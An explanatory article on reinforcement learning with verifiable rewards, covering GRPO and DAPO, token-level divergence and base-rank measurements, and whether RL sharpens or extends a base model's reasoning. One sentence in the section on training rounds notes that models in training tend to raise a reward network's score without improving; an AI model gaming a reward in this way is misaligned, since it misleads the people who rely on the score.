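# Which tokens change when reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning

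## What is being compared: a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem several times without being shown a solution, and a program checks each final answer. The training then updates the network to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The method needs problems that a program can check, mostly in mathematics (by comparing the final answer with a known one) and code (by running unit tests). OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known models trained this way.

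Reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy a lot. *DAPO* (2025) took Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems, and from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, an easier set.

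The base model is the network as pretraining left it, and the RL model is the same network after RLVR. One way to find out how their answers differ is to give both models exactly the same text and compare their predictions for the next token. At most positions, the two predictions are almost identical.

The "base" model is sometimes one that has already been trained to follow instructions. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from purely pretrained models for mathematics, but from instruction-trained models for code and visual problems, because RLVR straight from pretraining is unstable on those problems. In those cases, the comparison is with the model as it was just before RLVR.

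### Tokens and next-token distributions

A language model writes in tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, symbols. At each position $t$ the network reads the problem and everything written so far, and computes a score $z_{t,j}$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,j}/T)}{\sum_i \exp(z_{t,i}/T)}$$

These probabilities are the next-token distribution. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model chooses.

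Here is an invented example, which will come back later. The model has just finished a line of algebra, and only three tokens can follow. (A real vocabulary has many thousands, nearly all of them with a probability close to zero.)

| Candidate | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "But" | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "Now" | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The greedy token is the one with the highest probability, which is "So" for the base model and "But" for the RL model. A program that always takes the greedy token writes the same answer every time. Most experiments instead sample each token at random according to its probability, so the base model here would write "But" in 40% of its attempts. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. At 0.6, which both Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use, the base model's 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 become roughly 0.57,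 0.39 and 0.04. Both groups also apply top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 0.95 and drops the rest. "So" and "But" together reach 0.96, so "Now" is dropped.

The model adds each token it generates to the text and uses that text to predict the next token. If one attempt continues with "But" and another with "So", the model's input differs between them at every later position.

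### One round of training

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one problem from the current model (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*). Each answer $i$ then gets a reward $R_i$. *DeepSeekMath* used a second trained network to assign rewards. RLVR uses a fixed rule instead, partly because models in training tend to find ways to raise a reward network's score without getting better. To keep the rule simple, *DAPO* rewrote its training problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new answer is $a+b+c$.

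Next, GRPO compares each answer with its group. The result is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. (*DAPO* uses rewards of +1 and −1, but the advantages are the same after normalisation.) If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If all sixteen are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

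Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the answers get the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Leaving out the division removes this bias, but it also weakens the signal from a hard problem that the model has solved only once or twice, which may be the most useful signal.

The update then applies this one number to every token of the answer. If "But" appeared in one of the four correct answers, training pushes its probability up with weight 1.73. Every comma, digit and closing bracket in that answer gets the same weight, as does any mistake the model later corrected. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but a reward on the final answer alone doesn't identify which tokens made the answer correct. It therefore seems odd that most predictions barely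 change.

Two devices keep the update in check. The first looks at how far a token's probability has moved since the model sampled the answers:

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\pi$ stands for a model's probabilities, $q$ for the problem, $o_{i,t}$ for the token at position $t$ of answer $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ for the text before it. Training maximises, averaged over tokens,

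$$\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. For a token in a correct answer this means that raising its probability by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ earns nothing further in that round. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The second device is a penalty on the distance between the model in training and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was at the start. The distance is a KL divergence, defined below.

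### What DAPO changes

The DAPO algorithm drops the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the RL model's predictions close to the base model's. The paper *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from where it started, so holding it close makes little sense. This helps token-level comparisons, because if the two models still make similar predictions, the penalty can't be the reason.

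DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change it calls clip-higher. The stated reason is that a proportional limit restricts improbable tokens far more than probable ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.9 could rise to 1.08, so the limit has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. In early runs, the model's answers to a problem soon became nearly identical, and the looser limit slowed that loss of variety.

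The clip only removes the incentive to go further in a given round. If it were a hard cap and every round reached it, "But" would take five rounds to climb from 0.40 to 0.85 with a limit of 0.2, and four with a limit of 0.28. A token that starts at 0.01 would take twenty-five rounds to reach 0.85 with the lower limit and eighteen with the higher one. The algorithm therefore favors tokens that were already likely under the base model, and clip-higher reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

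Two of DAPO's other changes also affect how much each token influences training. DAPO discards problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and draws others until the batch is full. It also averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so every token has the same weight. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in an 8,000-token answer has an eighth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer.

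### Measuring a change at one position

Four quantities do most of the work in this literature. Token entropy measures how spread out a next-token distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example, the base model's entropy is 0.943 nats and the RL model's is 0.518, so training has made the probability more concentrated at this position. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the positions in the top fifth by entropy "forking tokens". They point out that the term "token entropy" is slightly misleading, because the entropy belongs to the position and not to the word that appears there. The entropy at a position where "But" appears can be high in one sentence and almost zero in the next.

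Entropy describes one model at a time. To compare two, the usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence has two drawbacks. Its value depends on the order of the two models. In the example, it is 0.573 nats from the base model to the RL model and 0.445 nats in the other direction. It also becomes infinite when $q$ assigns zero probability to a token that $p$ allows, which happens very often after top-p sampling removes the less likely tokens.

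*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, therefore uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. In the example, the average distribution is 0.30, 0.625 and 0.075. The two KL terms are 0.106 and 0.131, and the JS divergence is 0.118 nats. *Sparse but Critical* separates high from low divergence at 0.1, so the example only just counts as a high-divergence position, even though one token's probability rose from 0.40 to 0.85 and the greedy choice changed.

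The study computes these values on answers that the RL model wrote, feeding each stretch of text to both models. The measurements show where the base model would have to change to produce the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues use a cruder criterion. They call a position a disagreement position if the two models' greedy tokens differ. The example meets both definitions, but some positions meet only one. If training had moved the base model's probabilities from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the greedy token would change while the JS divergence stayed near 0.002. If it had moved them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the JS divergence would be 0.180 but the greedy token would stay the same. Percentages from studies that use different criteria therefore measure different things.

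The last quantity is base rank, the place of a token in the base model's own ordering:

$$\operatorname{rank}_{\text{base}}(v) = 1 + \#\{u : \pi_{\text{base}}(u) > \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\}$$

The RL model's new greedy token, "But", was the second most likely token in the base model, so its base rank was 2. If training had raised a token from the bottom of the vocabulary, that token's base rank would be in the thousands.

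### Measuring whole answers

An answer can be unlikely under the base model even if each of its tokens ranks near the top at its position, because the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the base model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.40, that exact sequence has a probability of about $10^{-20}$. Many other sequences may reach the same correct result, though, so the only practical way to learn how often the base model reaches it is to sample answers and count the correct ones.

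That is what pass@k records: the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ sampled answers. With $k = 1$ it is ordinary average accuracy. Drawing exactly $k$ answers would give a noisy figure, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them contains at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

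For a problem with 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is 0.767. When $k$ is large, pass@$k$ can be high even if the model rarely succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

### The two views

According to the sharpening view, RLVR makes a model more likely to give answers the base model could already produce, without adding new ability. The main statement of this view comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtake their RL counterparts at large $k$. *Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which RL chose among strategies learned in earlier training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, call sharpening the leading explanation and think the field has largely settled on it.

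The rival view is that RLVR can add ability, at least with the right problems or enough training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains on problems chained so that one answer feeds into the next, and suggests that such data may produce new skills. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims capacity "beyond the base model". *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained by RL on a number puzzle could handle larger puzzles and solution structures absent from training by reusing subtasks.

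Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability, since a new combination of old subtasks could be classified either way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes a middle position, holding that short training mainly draws out existing ability and that sustained training can add modest gains in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues, writing in the same year as Bangera and Gupta, describe the question as still under debate.

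Researchers turned to token-level evidence because accuracy and pass@k only count successes. The same nine-point gain on AIME could come from a slight shift in every prediction or a complete reversal of a few. The score also doesn't show whether the tokens the trained model now favors were close runners-up in the base model, as the sharpening view would suggest, or ranked far below the top. Divergences between the two models' predictions show how large the shifts are and where they occur, and base ranks show how close the favored tokens already were to the top.

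Comparing the two models does not show which changes matter. Zhang and colleagues observed that their RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model, and opened nearly every answer in the same way. Either habit might have caused the gain or merely accompanied it. To find out, they and the Qwen Pilot Team changed chosen tokens while a model was writing, let it continue from there, and checked whether its accuracy changed.

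## How many next-token predictions change, and where in the answer

Researchers compare two models' predictions by running both models over the same finished answer. At each position, both models predict the next token from the answer's existing text, regardless of what they predicted earlier. If each model generated its own answer, the texts would soon differ, and a difference between predictions at the 200th token could come from the preceding text rather than from the training.

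*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RL versions, a DAPO model and SimpleRL, which comes from a 2025 project that used GRPO with stricter limits on the updates. Each RL model generated 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 AIME, and the team computed the JS divergence between its next-token predictions and the base model's at every position. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

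Accuracy changed much more. With up to 8,000 tokens per answer, the base model was right in 8.2% of its attempts, SimpleRL in 25.5% and the DAPO model in 44.8%. SimpleRL roughly tripled the base model's accuracy, though fewer than one in fifty predictions changed noticeably. The DAPO result is more surprising in one respect, because most predictions stayed close to the base model's even without a KL penalty.

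The team's plain-language summary of *Sparse but Critical* compares a language model to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until it's unclear whether it is still the same ship. The planks stand for next-token distributions, which is a sensible choice because the distributions for all possible texts determine everything a model writes. However, the count of changed distributions covers only texts that the RL model wrote, which were solutions to competition problems.

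### Clipping limits, other models and other problems

The DAPO and SimpleRL models also trained on different data, so the gap between 83% and 98% has several possible causes. For a cleaner comparison, the team used DAPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, twice on the same problems. One run used DAPO's upper clipping limit of 0.28 and the other used the standard 0.2. The run with the 0.2 limit left more positions unchanged, but its largest changes were larger. One plausible reason is that the tighter limit produced a more confident model. When the RL model puts almost all its probability on one token, its prediction differs more from that of a base model that spread its probability over several tokens.

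The same sparse pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B after DAPO training and in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from outside the Qwen family, after SimpleRL training. It also appeared on the 2025 AIME, on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and on the problems the models had trained on, where one might expect denser changes.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes from the same Alibaba team, so it isn't an independent replication, but it adds two RL models, ORZ and UniReason. On AIME 2024, the KL divergences for these models and a DAPO model cluster sharply near zero. A different group, at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, trained UniReason and made its own token-level measurements comparing RL with imitation.

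### Supervised fine-tuning changes more predictions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual alternative to RL, trains a model to imitate given answers. *Sparse but Critical* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B this way on 42,000 answers from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and measured the JS divergence as before. The SFT model had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model, and the divergences were larger, so further training does not always change as few predictions as DAPO did.

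The weights themselves also moved further. The team measured this with the ratio

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum_i |w_i' - w_i|}{\sum_i \left(|w_i| + |w_i'|\right)}$$

where $w_i$ is one of the model's weights before training and $w_i'$ is the same weight afterwards. For Qwen2.5-32B, $\sigma$ was 0.00143 after RL and 0.00347 after SFT, with the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. Since the denominator counts the weights about twice, an RL value of 0.00143 means that the total change was roughly 0.3% of the total size of the weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the gap was wider, at 0.00136 against 0.00944. Small changes in the weights don't have to produce few changes in the predictions, so this is a separate finding and not an explanation of the sparsity.

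Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B. They trained the base model in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. The RL version, UniReason, learned from its own attempts with GRPO. The SFT version learned from correct answers written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the base model on MATH-500 and on IFEval, a non-mathematical test of instruction following.

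| Model | KL from base, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | KL from base, IFEval | Accuracy, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 60.4% | – | 69.2% |
| RL | 0.084 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 70.0% |
| SFT | 0.372 | 77.2% | 0.283 | 41.4% |

SFT moved the predictions more than four times as far on mathematics and gained less accuracy. On IFEval it moved them about fifteen times as far, and accuracy fell by 28 points, while the RL model's predictions and score both hardly changed. A large divergence is therefore no sign of a large improvement. (A second SFT version, which imitated the larger model's thinking mode, did better on MATH-500, with 85.0%, but also dropped to 42.3% on IFEval.)

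An average KL of 0.084 could come from a small shift at every position, or from a KL of 0.573 at about one position in seven, as in the "So"/"But" example, and zero at the rest. Huan and colleagues therefore also looked at how the base model ranked each token of an answer. For a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens in the RL model's answer had a different rank in the base model, compared with 390 in the SFT model's answer. For a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. These are raw counts from single examples, and a longer answer has more places where a rank can shift, but they fit the view that RL's changes are concentrated at a minority of positions.

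In both comparisons, the SFT models learned from text written by another model, while the RL models learned from their own. Imitating an unfamiliar style requires changing many predictions that have little to do with reasoning. The comparisons show that sparse change isn't a general result of fine-tuning, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on a model's own answers. Separating the two would require an SFT model trained on correct answers from its own base model.

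### How the changes build up during training

For the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Sparse but Critical* also scored earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It scored every checkpoint on the same answers, generated by the final model (checkpoint 200), so any difference between checkpoints comes from the model and not the text.

The JS divergence between the trained and base models' next-token predictions grew steadily throughout training. The 95th and 99th percentiles rose more than the lower ones, so the gap widened between the few positions that changed strongly and the rest.

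The team also checked whether the same positions were divergent throughout training. For each checkpoint, it compared the set of divergent positions with the final set using Jaccard overlap, the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap rose slowly for most of the run and then sharply near the end. Part of that rise follows from the design, because the overlap at checkpoint 200 is 1 by definition and a checkpoint saved shortly before is almost the same model. The slow rise before that is more informative, since it suggests that many of the final positions became divergent late in the run.

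Longer training might change a larger share of predictions. The Qwen3-8B run is evidence against this, since it lasted nearly twice as many steps and still left most predictions unchanged. But models can keep improving over much longer RL runs. In another run by the same team, Qwen3-32B stayed at 57–60% on AIME 2024 from about step 80 to step 180, then climbed past 70%. That run took more than 140,000 GPU hours to reach roughly step 500, and the team didn't investigate the late improvement further. It is unknown whether the later gains also came from changes at a few positions.

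### Where in the answer the changes fall

Answers differ in length, so *Sparse but Critical* divides each token's position by the length of the answer and averages the JS divergence at each relative position. The average is highest at the start, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. DAPO and SimpleRL both show this pattern, as do the Qwen3-8B and Mistral models. The paper interprets the early peak as reflecting the choice of an approach, and the late rise as reflecting how the model formats its final answer and when it stops. With SFT, divergence is also highest near the start but stays elevated throughout the answer.

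The averages are a poor guide to individual answers. In any one answer, high-divergence positions occur irregularly from beginning to end, and divergence varies widely between answers at every relative position.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, report a much narrower peak. They trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO, then ran the base and RL models over the RL models' answers to MATH-500. The KL divergence between each base model's predictions and its RL version's, measured in both directions, peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small after that.

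Olmo's answers usually start with a period because the prompt ends in an unfinished sentence. RL raised the probability that a blank line and the word "Okay" come next from 0.14 to 0.65. For Qwen3-14B, the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Forcing these openings on the base model recovers most of the accuracy gain from RL.

Averaging may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. The first tokens of all answers follow the same prompt, so a change there occurs at the same position every time and shows up fully in the average. Later changes fall at different positions in different answers. If one answer in fifty has a KL of 0.573 at its 500th token and the others have zero, the average at that position is 0.011, which looks like no change. A low average after the second token is therefore compatible with scattered high-divergence positions like those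 *Sparse but Critical* found in single answers.

The amount of training also differed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues sampled 512 answers per step for 300 steps, or about 154,000 answers. The DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B sampled 8,192 per step, or about 1.6 million by checkpoint 200. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and they cut answers off at 4,096 tokens during training, half the DAPO run's limit. A short run with small updates may first change how the answer opens, because that is easiest to change.

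The base models' earlier training is another likely cause. Olmo's training data included many synthetic reasoning traces, and 83% of them began with "Okay". The base model had already learned to reason at length after that word, so RL could improve the model a lot just by making the word more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes out solutions without any such opening. Openings that helped Olmo helped it little or not at all, so RL can improve a model like that less by changing the first two tokens.

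The clipping limits and the KL penalty can't explain the difference, because Wang, Dravid and colleagues used the same limits as DAPO (0.2 and 0.28) and no penalty. Neither study varied the remaining factors one at a time. The position curve for Olmo after a longer run that trains all the weights would help explain the difference.

### Which words appear at the changed positions

*Sparse but Critical* collects the tokens that the DAPO model wrote at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. They include common function words, words that organise an argument and some fragments of equations. Digits, operators and the structural parts of mathematical expressions dominate at positions with a divergence below 0.01. This makes sense, since both models can predict what follows "12 × 3 =", while a sentence can usually start in several ways.

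Huan and colleagues found similar words among tokens whose rank had shifted. "But" and "So" stand out in the RL model's answers to mathematics problems. In the puzzle about weights, the 15 shifted tokens included "Now" three times, along with "define", "add", "second" and the digit 2. In the resignation email, the shifted tokens included "formally" and the double angle brackets the request asked for. The SFT model's shifted tokens included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", even in the email, where they served no purpose.

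The word "the" is among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet across all its occurrences in the DAPO model's answers, the divergence was overwhelmingly low. A common word can rank near the top of the list even if only a few of its occurrences fall at changed positions, so a high rank doesn't show that RL teaches the model to use that word. Suppose "the" appears 200 times and diverges 10 times, while "However" appears 8 times and diverges 6 times. "The" ranks higher by count, but a given "However" is far more likely to mark a change.

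Divergence, like entropy, is a property of each position in the text, so even a high rate of divergence for a word wouldn't show that the models diverge wherever it appears. A model may write "the" because the grammar allows nothing else, or because it is starting with "the area of the triangle" instead of an equation. In the second case, choosing "the" also means choosing a method, and the original and RL-trained models can disagree about that choice.

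### What the count depends on

A figure such as 83% depends on how the researchers truncate the distributions. *Sparse but Critical* samples with top-p at 0.7 and computes the JS divergence on the truncated distributions. In the "So"/"But" example, the base model's 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 become 0.56, 0.44 and 0, because "So" and "But" are both needed to reach 0.7. The RL model gives "But" 0.85, so "But" is the only token left, with a probability of 1. Truncation therefore raises the JS divergence from 0.118 to 0.247.

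Truncation can also erase a difference between the models. If the base model gives its top three tokens 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and training changes these to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08, the full distributions have a JS divergence of 0.028. After truncation, both models keep only the first token, so the divergence is exactly zero. The same happens at every position where both models give the same token at least 0.7, so truncation creates part of the large spike at zero. The team therefore repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and with answers sampled at top-p 0.8 and 0.9, and most positions still had a divergence near zero. The truncated version is arguably better for comparing the models as people run them, since a token the sampler never picks can't affect an answer.

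The 83% are positions where the divergence is close to zero, while "high divergence" usually means above 0.1. The other 17% or so therefore include many modest shifts as well as high-divergence positions.

It is less clear how much depends on who wrote the text. Scoring the RL model's answers could miss changes on texts that it no longer writes, for instance if it has learned to avoid a bad approach entirely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* plots the KL divergences separately for answers by the base model and answers by the RL model, and the two histograms are almost the same. What does differ is the direction of the change at the token in the text, which the study measures as

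$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the text before it. In the example, this is +0.75 for "But" and −1.61 for "So". An RL-written text will usually contain "But" at that position and a base-written text will more often contain "So", while the KL divergence is the same in both cases. Accordingly, the histogram of $\Delta \log p$ has a tail of positive values for tokens that RL favors and a tail of negative values for tokens that the base model favors.

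The histograms use a logarithmic scale, however, so a tail twice as large would look only slightly different. There is a hint of such a difference in one of the experiments where *Sparse but Critical* swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote the answer, and SimpleRL supplied the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeded 0.03. SimpleRL supplied 7.6% of the tokens, although fewer than 2% of positions in its own answers had a divergence that wasn't close to zero. The reason may be that the base model wrote most of the text in the swapping experiment. The averaging could also contribute, because the 7.6% is an average that counts short and long answers equally, and the opening, where divergence is highest, takes up more of a short answer.

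A small percentage of a long answer can still be hundreds of tokens. In the same kind of experiment with the DAPO model, the divergence exceeded the threshold (0.08 here) at 11.9% of positions, or about one token in eight. The RL model supplied the token at these positions, an average of 410 per answer, and at 280 of them its token differed from the one the base model would have written.

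## Where the RL model's preferred token stood in the base model's ranking

When the RL model prefers a different token from the base model, the new token may have been the base model's close second choice or one it would almost never write. The sharpening view predicts close second choices. Researchers test this prediction with base rank, the token's position in the base model's ranking. The measure comes from work on chat models.

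### Base ranks in chat models

A base model, trained only to continue text, doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations and often on human ratings of its answers. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied how much this further training changes. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. Then they ran the base model over the same text and recorded its rank for each token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

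Of all positions, 77.7% were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted, although elsewhere the paper gives a shifted share of 5–7% for three pairs of models, including this one. Many of the shifted tokens were typical of a polite assistant, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or of refusals, such as "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, nearly all the tokens in the name "Chihuahua" and in the animal's weight and length were at unshifted positions. The base model could write the answer fluently by itself when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

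Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. To test this, they gave base models no further training, only a fixed prompt with three carefully styled examples. On the team's own evaluation, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b with this prompt matched or beat their chat-trained versions.

The method of sorting tokens by base rank carries over to RLVR, but the conclusion about style doesn't. RLVR models get more numerical answers right, and stylistic changes such as a courteous opening wouldn't correct a wrong answer, so at least some of the changed tokens must affect the reasoning.

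### Base ranks after RLVR

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four pairs of base and RL models. The base model answered the MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, and the team recorded which token the RL model would have preferred at each position. A position is unshifted if both models have the same greedy token, reranked if the RL model's token differs but is among the base model's top five, and shifted if it is outside the top five. The shifted category therefore starts at rank 6 here, compared with rank 4 in the chat study.

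| Base model | RL algorithm | Reranked | Shifted | Mean base rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The mean rank must cover only positions where the models disagree, because over all positions it would be barely above 1. At a disagreement, the lowest possible rank is 2, and each token ranked third or lower exceeds that by at least 1. A mean of 2.14 therefore implies that at least 86% of the new tokens were the base model's second choice. For the model trained with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, the mean of 2.39 implies at least 61%.

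The paper's table lists a few shifted positions for every pair, although its text reports "zero shifted positions in any pair" and its abstract says that the promoted token always comes from the base model's top five. The text also puts the reranked share at up to 4.1%, which is the sum of the PPO model's reranked and shifted shares, so it may combine the two categories there. For the GRPO models, the promoted token is outside the base model's top five in roughly one disagreement in a hundred. For the PPO model, this happens in about one disagreement in 34, or one token in 830.

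Akgül and colleagues take the ranks as evidence that RL selects among options the base model already had rather than teaching new capabilities. The table does show that the RL model's preferred token was nearly always near the top of the base model's list, at least on text the base model wrote.

### The positions that changed most

A count of all disagreements includes many near-ties, where a small nudge is enough to swap the first and second choices. *Sparse but Critical* looks only at high-divergence positions, with a JS divergence above 0.1, in answers that the RL model wrote. One of its measures is top-$k$ overlap:

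$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|\text{top-}k(\pi_{\text{base}}) \cap \text{top-}k(\pi_{\text{RL}})|}{k}$$

In the "So"/"But" example, the overlap is 0 for $k = 1$, because the models have different greedy tokens, and 1 for $k = 2$, because both have "So" and "But" in their top two. In the real models, overlap also rises sharply from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$. For $k \geq 2$, it averages more than 80% for SimpleRL and slightly less for the DAPO model.

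The study found that the RL model's greedy token already ranked first in the base model at around 30% of high-divergence positions, so RL changed the token's probability but not its rank. Over 80% of the DAPO model's greedy tokens and over 90% of SimpleRL's were in the base model's top three.

These figures include positions where the greedy token stayed the same, which makes RLVR look more conservative than it is. Leaving those positions out gives the share of changed greedy tokens that the base model had ranked second or third. This share can also be calculated, at least roughly, for the other two studies.

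| Trained model | Changed greedy tokens with base rank 2 or 3 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 65% |
| DAPO (Qwen2.5-32B), high-divergence positions | at least about 71% |
| SimpleRL (Qwen2.5-32B), high-divergence positions | at least about 86% |
| The four RLVR models in the previous table | at least about 80–90% |

By this measure, the DAPO model isn't very far from the chat model. Up to 29% of its changed tokens at high-divergence positions came from rank 4 or below, compared with 35% for the chat model. This is partly because the JS threshold excludes near-ties, which would all add to the share at rank 2. The chat model changed its greedy token at 22% of positions, far more often than the RLVR models that Akgül and colleagues studied. Still, the claim that RLVR only swaps the base model's top two or three candidates fits SimpleRL better than DAPO.

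SFT reached further down the base model's ranking than either. The SFT model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, had a lower top-$k$ overlap with the base model than the DAPO model did, and more of its preferred tokens came from outside the base model's top three. A high rank alone is weak evidence that a model learned nothing new, because grammar and the preceding text rule out nearly the whole vocabulary, so a good language model ranks most tokens in almost any fluent text highly. The SFT result shows that ranks can at least reflect a larger change when there is one.

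### Rank and probability

A token's rank doesn't show much about how often the base model would write it. In the example, "But" ranks second with a probability of 0.40. After "12 × 3 =", some wrong number also ranks second, but with a probability of perhaps 0.001. If RL raised both tokens to 0.85, the two changes would look the same in a table of base ranks.

A token outside the base model's top five can still be fairly likely. A token at rank 6 can have a probability of up to one sixth, since the five tokens above it must each be at least as likely. If a sentence could start equally well with any of eight words, the base model might give each a probability of about 0.12. Akgül and colleagues would count promoting the sixth of these words as "shifted", even though the base model writes that word quite often.

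*Sparse but Critical* also records the base probability of the RL model's greedy token. This probability was below 0.01 at about 5% of the DAPO model's high-divergence positions and at almost none of SimpleRL's. Promotions from very low probability are uncommon even without a KL penalty. However, the 0.01 cutoff is low enough that tokens with base probabilities of 0.02 and 0.40 fall in the same group. The experiments sampled with top-p at 0.7. At that setting, a base model will usually drop a token at 0.02 as well as one at 0.009, because more probable tokens already reach the total of 0.7.

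### How the clipping limit affects deeper ranks

A proportional clipping limit restricts improbable tokens the most, so DAPO's looser limit should allow more of them to become likely. Comparing the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs that differ only in this limit tests this directly.

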